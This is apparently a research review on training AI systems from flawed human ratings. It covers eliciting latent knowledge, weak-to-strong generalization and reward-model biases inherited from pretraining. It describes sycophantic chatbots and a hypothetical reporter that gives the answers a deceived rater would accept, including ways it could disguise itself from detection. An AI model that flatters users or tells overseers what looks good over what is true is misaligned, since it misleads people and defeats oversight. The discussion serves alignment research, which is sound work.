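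People distinguish one another's goals from their mistakes every day, and they often agree. If a tutor comparing two stories skips the last page and picks the weaker one, we call it a mistake because we assume that tutors want to judge the whole story. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions and argue that people must already hold them when they interpret behavior, since observation alone couldn't have taught them. They hope that a few minimal assumptions of this kind would let a program infer the rest.

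Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, explains why the problem matters to anyone who wants to do better than people. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, a program must find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any series of observations. He thinks even this problem remains wide open.

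A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces that person's mistakes, so the usual way of improving a model, making its predictions more accurate, can't make it better than the person. A program that does better needs an account of which behaviour is mistaken and should be discarded, and Christiano regards this account as "the main affair". He suspects that writing one would be as hard as describing human behaviour in full, although simple accounts have been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving. The psychologists' formulas also relied on a simple account of error, treating a judge's departures from a fixed set of weights as mistakes to discard.

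### Giving the right answer or the rater's answer

A model might work out the right answer and still not give it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after any series of actions. Some actions protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it and make the camera show a false picture. To predict the false picture, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The researchers want to train a second part, the reporter, that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

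"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers training a reporter, a model that answers questions about what an AI system knows, on cases simple enough for people to judge. Two kinds of reporter would do well. The direct translator would put the system's own calculations into human terms, while the human simulator would work out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers would differ only when the camera fooled the person. If people answered every training question correctly, both would fit the labels perfectly. If people made a mistake, the human simulator would fit better because it would reproduce the mistake.

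In the story discussed earlier, a character dies in March and dances at a wedding three months later. Suppose a developer uses the tutors' answers to train a model to judge whether plots are consistent, and ten of the twelve tutors miss contradictions like this one. A model that compared the dates correctly would lose marks on every such story, and more labels from the same tutors would only increase the pressure to match their answers. When raters share an error, training can therefore penalise a correct answer, which is worse than leaving two accounts tied.

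Christiano and his co-authors are looking for a method that works even in the worst case, and they treat any plausible way a method could fail as a reason to keep looking. They don't claim that training will always produce the human simulator.

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal, Yudkowsky (2022) argues more broadly that raters' errors are regular enough to describe compactly and predict, so the best prediction of their answers includes the errors. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned and maximised people's ratings would kill them.

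Neural networks can tolerate a great many bad labels if the labels aren't all wrong in the same way. They can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the right label remains slightly more common than any single wrong one. But if every labeller read a continental 7, with a bar through its stem, as a 4, the network would learn to do the same.

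The second part needs more support. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about Yudkowsky's claim, one participant asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. The other replies that an approximation would be harmless if it were close everywhere, but that people's ratings are sometimes wildly wrong. The first example is that someone at a theme park might spend 95 per cent of the day queuing but remember it as about 30 per cent. Another is that people misjudge how much a long commute will affect their happiness. These examples are good evidence that ratings can be far from what people care about, but they fall far short of showing that the result would be fatal.

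### Sycophancy

The best-known error that raters share in chatbot training is a preference for answers that agree with the user. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy, as when a chatbot endorses a user's false belief. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed human comparisons of chatbot answers and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. A reward model can learn this preference through ordinary training, because agreement helps predict which answer raters will choose.

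Sharma and colleagues also found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. They could show this because they tested common misconceptions, for which they already knew the truth. They could have concluded from the comparisons alone that people like agreement, but not that this preference had led them to choose wrong answers.

Training a chatbot on such preferences can make the problem worse. One participant in the dialogue explains that raters penalise the misleading answers they catch and reward the ones they miss, so training selects for answers that only look good. The same participant considers having people rate a fixed set of examples, so that the AI system never learns directly from their reactions. But developers would still use those ratings to build a reward model, and the system could learn to exploit that instead.

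Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its merit and the appeal of its flattery, which vary independently and by the same amount. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, its merit and flattery will each be about 1.8 standard deviations above average. Choosing on merit alone would have given an answer about 2.5 standard deviations above average in merit, with average flattery. If a chatbot can keep becoming more flattering after its merit can no longer improve, further training will mostly add flattery.

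In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because the chatbot had become too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Those users were a poor check because they were likely to enjoy the flattery too.

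Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that eleven leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants in their experiments rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality.

### What trusted labels cost

Accounts that fit every label equally well can still differ on merit, so an independent measurement of merit can distinguish between them. In Li and Cai's example, a quiet, ironic story has a merit of 1.5 in one world and −1.5 in the other. One accurate score for that story would show which world we are in.

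Real measurements contain random error, so it takes more than one. Li and Cai calculate how many trusted labels someone would need in order to choose a good mix of supervisors. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ trusted labels for randomly chosen items, the expected error above that of the best mix is at most

$$\frac{v^2(m-1)}{n},$$

where $v^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared size of a trusted label. For twelve tutors this is $11v^2/n$, so 1,100 trusted labels would bring the expected loss down to 1 per cent of $v^2$. The cost depends on the number of tutors and not on the size of the student model. Li and Cai also prove that, apart from a constant factor, no method can do better in the worst case.

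A separate analysis calculates how many labels it takes to decide whether a student would improve on its supervisors. In simulations with up to 256 such questions, about 100 trusted labels were enough when all the questions depended on the same unknown quantity. When each question depended on a different quantity, it took 749.

These requirements are modest compared with the 60,000 comparisons that Ziegler and colleagues collected for their summariser, but choosing a mix of tutors is a smaller task than correcting their errors. Because the weights in Li and Cai's mixes add up to one, if all twelve tutors overrate quiet endings by 1.2, every mix will too. The programme would have to measure this error to remove it.

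Detecting a shared bias may not take many trusted labels if someone already suspects the endings. Suppose the director asks trusted readers to mark 100 pairs in which only one story ends quietly. If the gap between the tutors' marks and the trusted marks has a standard deviation of 3, the average gap will have a standard error of 0.3. A bias of 1.2 would be four times the standard error, which is hard to dismiss as chance, and the director could subtract the estimated bias from the model's scores. Checking fifty traits that nobody had reason to suspect would take more labels, because a few would look biased by chance even if they weren't.

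Random selection can also miss rare cases. If the tutors' worst mistakes involve a kind of story that makes up one in a thousand, a random sample of 500 stories will contain none of that kind about 61 per cent of the time. Li and Cai show that this kind of loss can be large even when the usual statistical summaries of the data look harmless. A director who knows which kind of story to look for can avoid the loss by seeking out examples.

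The trusted readers must not share the error. Graduates of the same programme might apply the handbook conscientiously and still confirm all the tutors' prejudices.

### Assumptions about how people err

An assumption about raters' mistakes can sometimes replace most of the trusted labels. Suppose each supervisor's labels are a scaled copy of the truth plus a remainder, and this remainder is unrelated to what the student would learn from any other supervisor. Li and Cai show that with at least three such supervisors, the labels determine everything needed to choose a mix except one number. Estimating that number from trusted labels leaves an expected loss of at most $v^2/n$, however many supervisors there are. But the assumption largely rules out the kind of shared error at issue here, and nobody can tell from the supervisors' labels whether the assumption holds.

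*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the student, a strong language model, already has several ways of answering, called latent concepts, and that the desired model differs from it only in how often it uses each one. The weak supervisor's labels give distorted information about which concepts to use.

Under this assumption, Somerstep and colleagues prove that training directly on the weak labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes. Refinement, in which the strong model sees some of the weak labels as examples and produces new labels, also leaves such an error. The new labels are still wrong because the strong model can't infer from distorted examples exactly which concept it should use. A more elaborate statistical procedure, called deconvolution, does converge on the right answers, but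 it requires the strong model's own data as well as the weak labels, and the mathematical form of both must be known in advance. The researchers offer deconvolution as proof that current methods can be improved, and say that it may not be practical.

Christiano and colleagues try to detect the human simulator by the way people reason. Suppose that when the vault's AI system takes some harmless-looking action, there is a 49 per cent chance that it tampers with the camera and, independently, a 1 per cent chance that it stops the thief. People who don't understand the action see only that the diamond often looks safe afterwards, and they treat tampering and a successful defence as alternative explanations. The human simulator would therefore give each about a 25 per cent chance but almost never report both. Independent events with those probabilities would occur together about 6 per cent of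 the time. Researchers could penalise a reporter for this discrepancy without knowing whether the diamond was safe in any particular case.

However, a reporter could learn to disguise the pattern by starting from the human simulator's answers, finding the places where they would look suspicious, and adjusting them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or respond more to changes in the system's calculations. A human simulator could pass that test by using those calculations as a source of random numbers to choose among the explanations a person would consider possible.

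Some assumptions are easier to defend. The tutors might agree that their verdicts after rereading are closer to their standard than their verdicts at the end of a long afternoon. If their preference for quiet endings shrank from 1.2 to 0.4 when they reread, the programme could treat the missing 0.8 as error. It would need the tutors' assumption to do so, because the verdicts alone would show the change but not which set was closer to the standard. Rereading also couldn't show whether the remaining 0.4 was a mistake.

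### Waiting to see what happens

For some questions, people can wait for the answer and use it as a label. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this with news events in *Future-as-Label*. They froze a collection of news articles at a given date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. A language model read only the earlier articles and gave a probability $p$ that the answer was yes. Its reward was $\ln p$ if the event happened and $\ln(1-p)$ if it didn't. Under this rule, forecasters do best on average by giving their honest probability.

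The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion adjustable weights, on 5,120 of these questions. They then tested it on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. The original model scored 0.247 and the trained one 0.179. A model of the same generation with about seven times as many weights scored 0.211.

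Pooling helped much less. When the researchers took the median of seven forecasts from the original model, its score improved only to 0.239. On a second test of 500 generated questions, the median scored slightly worse than a single forecast, at 0.248 against 0.243, while training on outcomes lowered the score to 0.198. We would expect this if the seven forecasts shared most of their errors.

The researchers work for the company that sells the method. They used another language model to decide which events had happened, so some of the labels may be wrong, and they didn't compare training on outcomes with training on human ratings. Still, the labels depended on events that took place after the forecasts and that the forecasting model couldn't have influenced.

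Many of the things raters judge have no outcome that could show a rating to be wrong. Yudkowsky argues that false beliefs get corrected when the predictions people make from them fail, but that nothing comparable corrects a mistaken goal. If the writing programme judged stories by whether they were still in print after twenty years, a model trained on old stories might show that the tutors had badly underestimated how long stories with loud endings last. The tutors could still reply that publishers keep plenty of sentimental books in print, and no sales record would prove them wrong.

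## How far do strong models outdo weak supervisors on preference data?

Labels alone can't show whether a model has corrected an error that all its raters share. But researchers who have the correct answers can withhold them, train a model on worse labels, and check how many correct answers it gives anyway. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) did this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small language model in place of human raters. They wanted to find out how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They had no such systems to test, so they gave their strongest models much weaker supervisors.

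### Supervisor, student and ceiling

Each experiment used three models. The researchers trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Then they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well a model of that size could do the task, and called its accuracy the ceiling.

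The student's accuracy usually fell between the other two. A ratio called performance gap recovered measures how far it got:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 70 per cent of the time, the student 72 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, the student has recovered 2 of the 10 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 20 per cent. A student that only matches its supervisor recovers nothing, and one that does worse has a negative score. The researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when a student does better than its supervisor.

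All the models were built like GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest.

### Good results on language, poor results on preferences

The researchers took the language tasks from 22 public datasets on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, and turned them into questions with two possible answers. Students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even when their supervisors were far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

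The researchers then added a confidence loss, a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the supervisor's label contradicts it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. When the two models were close in size, it sometimes made the results worse.

In chess puzzles, where the task was to find the best move, students could recover more than 40 per cent of the gap when they were only a little larger than their supervisors, but they recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered less. Results improved when the small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next.

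Strong models improved less on their weak supervisors in reward modelling than in the other tasks. The experiments used the human comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models, and counted the human's choice as the correct label. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's accuracy and that of a strong model trained on the correct labels. They almost never recovered more than 20 per cent, even when the supervisor wasn't much smaller than the student. Training through a series of intermediate-sized models didn't help.

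An extra stage of training raised recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that also had the extra training. In this stage, before showing the student any preferences, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the conversations and of all the candidate answers, good and bad. Some of those answers may have come from people or stronger models, so the text itself may have helped the student. Recovery reached 30 to 40 per cent when the researchers also stopped training at the best moment. But they could find that moment only by checking the student against the human labels, which someone with only weak labels couldn't do.

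Burns and colleagues leave open why the results differ between language tasks and preferences. One possible reason is that a large language model needs little help to tell a happy review from an angry one, while OpenAI's raters were following instructions that the model had probably never seen. A small supervisor may have conveyed those instructions badly.

### Which errors the student drops

On questions with two possible answers, a student's gain over its supervisor is the share of questions on which it corrects the supervisor's error minus the share on which it replaces a correct label with a wrong one. The student that went from 70 to 72 per cent might have disagreed with its supervisor on 10 per cent of the questions, correcting an error on 6 per cent and introducing one on 4 per cent. A student that was always right would have disagreed on 30 per cent.

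Burns and colleagues found that students generally agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have copied some errors. On the ChatGPT comparisons, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. In theory, a student with unlimited data would copy its supervisor exactly and do no better than it. Yet larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. The researchers suspect that pretrained models have trouble fitting the mistakes of other, smaller models, at least when data are limited.

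Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for numerical marks. Let $f(x)$ be an item's true mark, $w(x)$ the supervisor's mark and $s(x)$ the student's. Then

$$\mathbb{E}(s-f)^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}(w-f)^2 - \mathbb{E}(s-w)^2.$$

The last term is the misfit, the average squared difference between the student's marks and the labels it learned from. The student's error is therefore smaller than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

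The proof uses a form of Pythagoras's theorem. Each possible way of marking the items is a point in space. The ones the student can express form a convex set, meaning that the student can also express any average of two of them. Training picks the point $s$ in this set that is closest to the supervisor's marks $w$. If the true marks $f$ are also in the set, the angle at $s$ between the lines to $w$ and $f$ is at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from $w$ to $f$ is therefore at least the squared distance from $w$ to $s$ plus the squared distance from $s$ to $f$.

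To see what this does to a rater's errors, suppose that a story's true merit is $2p$, where $p$ is 1 if the plot works and −1 if it doesn't. A tutor's mark is

$$w = 2p + q + t.$$

Here $q$ is 1 for a quiet ending and −1 for a loud one, and $t$ is 1 if the tutor read the story after lunch and −1 if before. If $p$, $q$ and $t$ vary independently and each value is equally likely, the tutor's average squared error is 2. A model given only the text can't represent $t$, so with enough data it learns $2p + q$. Its misfit is 1, and its error is also 1, half the tutor's.

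The student model doesn't reproduce the effect of lunch on the raters' judgments, but it fully reproduces their preference for quiet endings, because a capable model can easily distinguish a quiet ending from a loud one. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a model will correct its raters, since the preferences raters share tend to concern features of the text, which a capable model can learn.

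We can calculate the misfit without the true marks, so we could use the inequality to estimate how much the student has improved, provided the student can express those marks. Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser version for students that can only come close, with extra error terms that shrink as the student improves and the data grow. In their experiments, the gain closely matched the misfit. Their proofs assume squared error and a convex set of possible students, which generally rules out adjusting the whole model.

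Li and Cai give an example in which the student can't express part of what makes an item good, which adds 2 to its error regardless of the labels. Its supervisors have an average squared error of 5, made up of components of 4 and 1. If the student can represent only the smaller component, it doesn't pick up the larger one, and its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the larger component, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the supervisors'.

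The most accurate rater may therefore not be the best one to learn from. Given enough stories, a tutor whose marks vary with whether they have eaten lunch could train a better model than a steadier tutor with a mild but constant bias. Li and Cai prove that weighting supervisors based on their own errors can leave the student with many times more avoidable error than the best weighting would.

### Training on one group's preferences and testing on another's

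A student might also learn quirks of one dataset that are useless elsewhere. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* with six preference datasets, three about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). The supervisors were open models: Llama models with 1 billion adjustable weights and Qwen models with 1.7 billion. The students were models from the same two families with 8 billion weights.

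For each collection, the researchers trained the supervisor on the original labels for half of the training pairs, then trained the student on the supervisor's labels for the other half. They tested the student on unseen pairs from the same collection and, without further training, on the other two collections that concern the same quality. They averaged the results over three runs. The table gives the percentage of pairs each Llama model judged correctly after training on HelpSteer3.

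| Test pairs from | Supervisor | Student | Student with anchoring | Large model trained on original HelpSteer3 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 77.6 | 79.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 68.7 | 71.8 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 53.0 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 61.0 |

On HelpSteer3 itself, the ordinary student recovered 32 per cent of the gap. On Anthropic Helpful, it did little better than guessing, while a large model trained on Anthropic's own labels scored 72.6 per cent. In other cases, the student's gain over its supervisor disappeared on a different dataset. A Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its supervisor by 3.1 points on that dataset but tied with it on RAIL. A Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss beat its supervisor by 1.2 points on that dataset but fell 0.4 points behind it on Anthropic Harmless.

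The full results are more positive than the paper's title suggests. With ordinary training, students beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar collections. The average gain was 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 points on the collections they had trained on. One reason is that the small supervisors also did badly on unfamiliar preferences. Students sometimes did worse than their supervisors on familiar collections too. For example, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 3 points below its supervisor on HelpSteer3 itself. This fits the warning from Somerstep and colleagues that training on a weak model's outputs can make a strong model worse.

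The confidence loss, so effective on the language tasks, did better than ordinary training in only six of the twelve tests on familiar collections.

Le and colleagues propose a method called anchoring. While the student learns from the supervisor's labels, they penalise it for moving its internal representation of each answer too far from that of an untouched copy of the pretrained model. This is meant to preserve general features that are useful for judging answers, which training on a single dataset might distort.

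On the unfamiliar collection, the ordinary student was on average 6.4 points less accurate than a large model trained on that collection's own labels. A large model trained on the first collection's original labels was still 5.2 points less accurate, so that part of the gap came from the change of collection and not from the weak supervisor. Anchoring reduced the remaining 1.15 points to 0.23, which removed most of the loss caused by weak labels but only a small part of the total gap.

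Anchoring also failed in one case that the researchers examined closely. When they trained Qwen models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on Anthropic Helpful, the anchored student scored 56.8 per cent and its supervisor scored 59.4. A large model trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels scored 58.4, so better labels from that collection wouldn't have raised the student to its supervisor's score.

These tests can't show why preferences transfer badly, because the collections differ in many ways. Prompts in HelpSteer3 are more than three times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful. Anthropic recorded which of two answers a person preferred, whereas HelpSteer3 combines graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. A student that does badly on a new collection may have learned quirks of the old one. Or the two groups of raters may have had different standards,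 in which case the student could do badly even if it had learned the first group's standard perfectly.

A supervisor may also have to label data unlike the data it was trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested this by having an image classifier label pictures with 19 kinds of distortion. For 11 of them, the student trained on those labels did worse than its supervisor. The researchers also took supervisors trained on comparisons about helpfulness and had them judge comparisons about harmlessness.

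Their solution uses several supervisors and adjusts how much the student relies on each one during training. In most cases, the most accurate supervisor got the greatest weight, although the method used no correct labels for the new data. Training starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree. That makes sense if they make different mistakes, but those examples also include any mistakes they share.

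### When a recovery of 1,537 per cent means very little

Performance gap recovered is hard to interpret when the gap is small. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen supervisor scored 87.97 per cent and the ceiling model 88.05 per cent. The test had 1,222 pairs, so the 0.08-point gap amounts to one pair. The student trained with the confidence loss scored 89.20 per cent, about 15 pairs more than its supervisor, which gives a recovery of 1,537.5 per cent.

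If the ceiling model had got two more pairs wrong, the same student's recovery would have been about −1,500 per cent. Scores typically varied by five to nine pairs between runs, so chance could easily have reversed the sign. Le and colleagues warn about this problem and also report the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor, which here is 1.2 points.

The ceiling isn't a true upper limit either. In five of the twelve tests on familiar collections, the ordinary student beat the large model trained on the original labels by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Some of these differences may be luck, but the result would make sense if the supervisor had smoothed out random error, as the psychologists' formulas did. The supervisor gives the student a probability for each pair instead of one recorded choice, and a careless verdict has less influence on that probability. The student would then follow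 the raters' shared standard more consistently, including any error in it.

### Small models in place of human raters

The reward modelling tests score the student against another set of preference labels, usually from people. A student that recovered the whole gap would predict those labels as well as the ceiling model, which is trained on them. It would have exceeded the small language model that supervised it, but not the raters. If OpenAI's raters all preferred flattering answers, the ceiling model would learn to rate those answers higher, and a student that didn't would score worse on the test.

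The supervisor is a small model, and large models may find its errors unusually hard to copy. Burns and colleagues expect human errors to be easier to copy, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Their results may therefore be too optimistic.

The researchers' second reason for caution is that their students had already been trained on a great deal of human writing related to the tasks. The labels may only have had to bring out abilities that the students had picked up from people. To test whether a student could do well without this advantage, the researchers used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label pictures for a stronger model whose initial training had used images without labels. The student still became much more accurate than AlexNet. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend entirely on earlier human examples, at least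 for images, but it doesn't show what would happen with preferences.

A more direct test would use human supervisors, and Burns and colleagues suggest eight- and nine-year-old schoolchildren. The later experiments by Jeon and colleagues and by Le and colleagues still used small models as supervisors. *Trust Functions* (2026) depends even more on having a model as the supervisor, because its method uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict which of its labels are correct, then trains the student only on those. Applying this method to the twelve tutors would require some other sign of when each one was likely to be right.

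Translation would be a good place to try using humans as the weak supervisors, because Freitag and colleagues have already had professionals rejudge translations that WMT's raters had scored. Researchers could train a large model only on the original raters' verdicts and check whether it agreed with the professionals more often than those raters did. The hardest test would be the freely reworded German translation that the original raters had underrated. If student models drop only the errors they can't easily represent, the model would probably learn the raters' preference for literal wording, which is easy to detect, and underrate that translation too.

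## What does the pretrained model add that the raters did not supply?

When a student model is more accurate than its supervisor, the extra accuracy must come from something other than the labels, most likely pretraining. But pretraining can also give a model preferences that have little to do with accuracy. Suppose the writing programme trained two reward models on the same tutors' verdicts but started from different language models. One might favour stories about independence and the other stories about family, even if the tutors had shown neither preference.

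A team led by University of Oxford researchers has found roughly this kind of difference between reward models built on Meta's Llama language models and those built on Google's Gemma models.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, compared ten public reward models by having each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a piece of text that a language model handles as one unit, such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma's about 256,000. This exhaustive token search is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer, which a sample of a chatbot's answers might miss.

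One developer had trained two of the ten models on the same preference data, starting from Gemma for one and Llama for the other. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", followed closely by "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly to fragments of computer code in the Llama-based model.

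Among the ten models, those with the same base tended to rank tokens similarly. So did models with similar positions on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and leaderboard position explained much more of the similarity than the base model did. After the researchers controlled for leaderboard position, the base model's contribution was small and statistically marginal.

Common English words also tended to score higher, even after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative the words were. The effect was clearest when the question was about the worst thing ever. How often people use a word has little to do with whether it is a good answer, so the researchers suspect the effect came from pretraining.

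### Agency and communion

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, made the comparison more systematic by using word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills". The other covers communion, forming and keeping relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

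The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They compared the typical ranks of words of agency and words of communion in ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words of agency higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words of communion higher. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that gave high scores to words like "success" regardless of the question would have ranked them highly for both kinds of question.

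The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, and only relative. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model, compared with 5 and 0 for a Gemma-based model.

Another set of lists, based on a theory of moral intuitions, gave less consistent results. On the question about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the question about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the models that ranked the words higher on the first question also ranked them higher on the second, which suggests a general tendency to score those words highly more than a judgement about what they mean.

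These public models differed in size as well as base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

### The difference before reward training

If the reward models inherited these leanings, the language models should already have them. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. They found the same pattern, including the reversal, both in the versions that had only been pretrained and in the versions that Google and Meta had tuned to follow instructions.

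They also compared the two models across every token in both vocabularies. In theory, RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward, so for any two language models one can calculate the reward that would turn the first into the second. If an answer has probability $p$ under the first model and $q$ under the second, that reward is $\ln(q/p)$, apart from an added constant and a choice of scale.

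Used directly, this formula exaggerates differences between answers that neither model would ever give. A rise from 10 to 40 per cent gives a reward of 1.4, but a rise from one in $10^{18}$ to one in $10^{12}$ gives 13.8. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying by the average of the two probabilities:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,\ln\frac{q}{p}.$$

The first rise now scores 0.35 and the second almost zero. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure ranked those ten words highest.

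When they applied it to the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lower than everything except a formatting symbol. They then compared every pairing of seven Llama models with three Gemma models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion weights. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size. This comparison used only one question, but it involved no reward model, so the reward models' raters can't be the source of the difference.

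A base model can therefore influence a chatbot in two ways. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model during training preserves some of the base model's tendencies. If developers build the reward model from the same base, its scores may favour those tendencies too.

### Identical comparisons, different starting points

In the most direct test, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on it.

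When the two models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them was widest at the first saved copy, narrowed over the first four, and then persisted. Each step used 16 comparisons, so the narrowing had largely finished before the models had gone through the data once, and a second pass didn't close the gap. Both models shifted towards each other as it narrowed. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

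The researchers repeated the training with a different set of comparisons, varying the number from 13,000 to 106,000. They also tried a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, and examined two reward models that another developer had trained on far more data.

| Bases | Comparisons used in training | Agency–communion difference at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrower than at the start, but still open |
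| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Much reduced |
| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma (another developer's models) | More than 630,000 | Still wide |

The amount of data mattered, but the choice of dataset made little difference. Mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took an estimated 100,000 comparisons or more. Qwen leaned even more strongly towards communion than Gemma, and training on the 77,000 comparisons didn't reduce this leaning.

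So many comparisons may have had little effect because few were relevant to the base model's leaning. Suppose that leaning counts for as much as $k$ comparisons. In a simple statistical model, $n$ comparisons that bear on the same choice would leave $k/(k+n)$ of it. With $k = 50$, 50 relevant comparisons would remove half of the leaning. But if only one comparison in a thousand involves a choice between something like freedom and something like love, a set of 77,000 contains 77 relevant ones, and 39 per cent of the leaning would remain. A finite set of labels doesn't settle how to judge the choices it leaves out, so raters can't correct a leaning that their comparisons rarely involve.

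On the same assumptions, 630,000 comparisons would leave only about 7 per cent, so the simple model doesn't explain the last pair in the table. That pair's developer used a training method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and Christian and colleagues think this may have preserved the base model's leanings as well. If so, anchoring a student to its pretrained representations, which helped on unfamiliar preference data, could also preserve leanings from pretraining.

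There are other reasons not to treat 100,000 as a general threshold. The researchers tested two dimensions of value in small models and trained a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones fixed. Adjusting the whole model might have removed more of the difference. They acknowledge that one-word answers limit the questions they can ask, although the 2025 study found similar patterns in high-scoring longer answers. They also don't know how a reward model inherits a leaning.

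### How much else affects the scores

Two language models trained on the same body of text can still produce different reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of text they learned from. The researchers then trained reward models from each one on the same preference data.

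The reward models were almost equally accurate on new examples like those in their training data. But when two with different pretraining picked the best of the same 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Chance in pretraining can affect a reward model's choices even when it learned from the same people's writing. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between Llama and Gemma, because that difference appears across many sizes and several releases.

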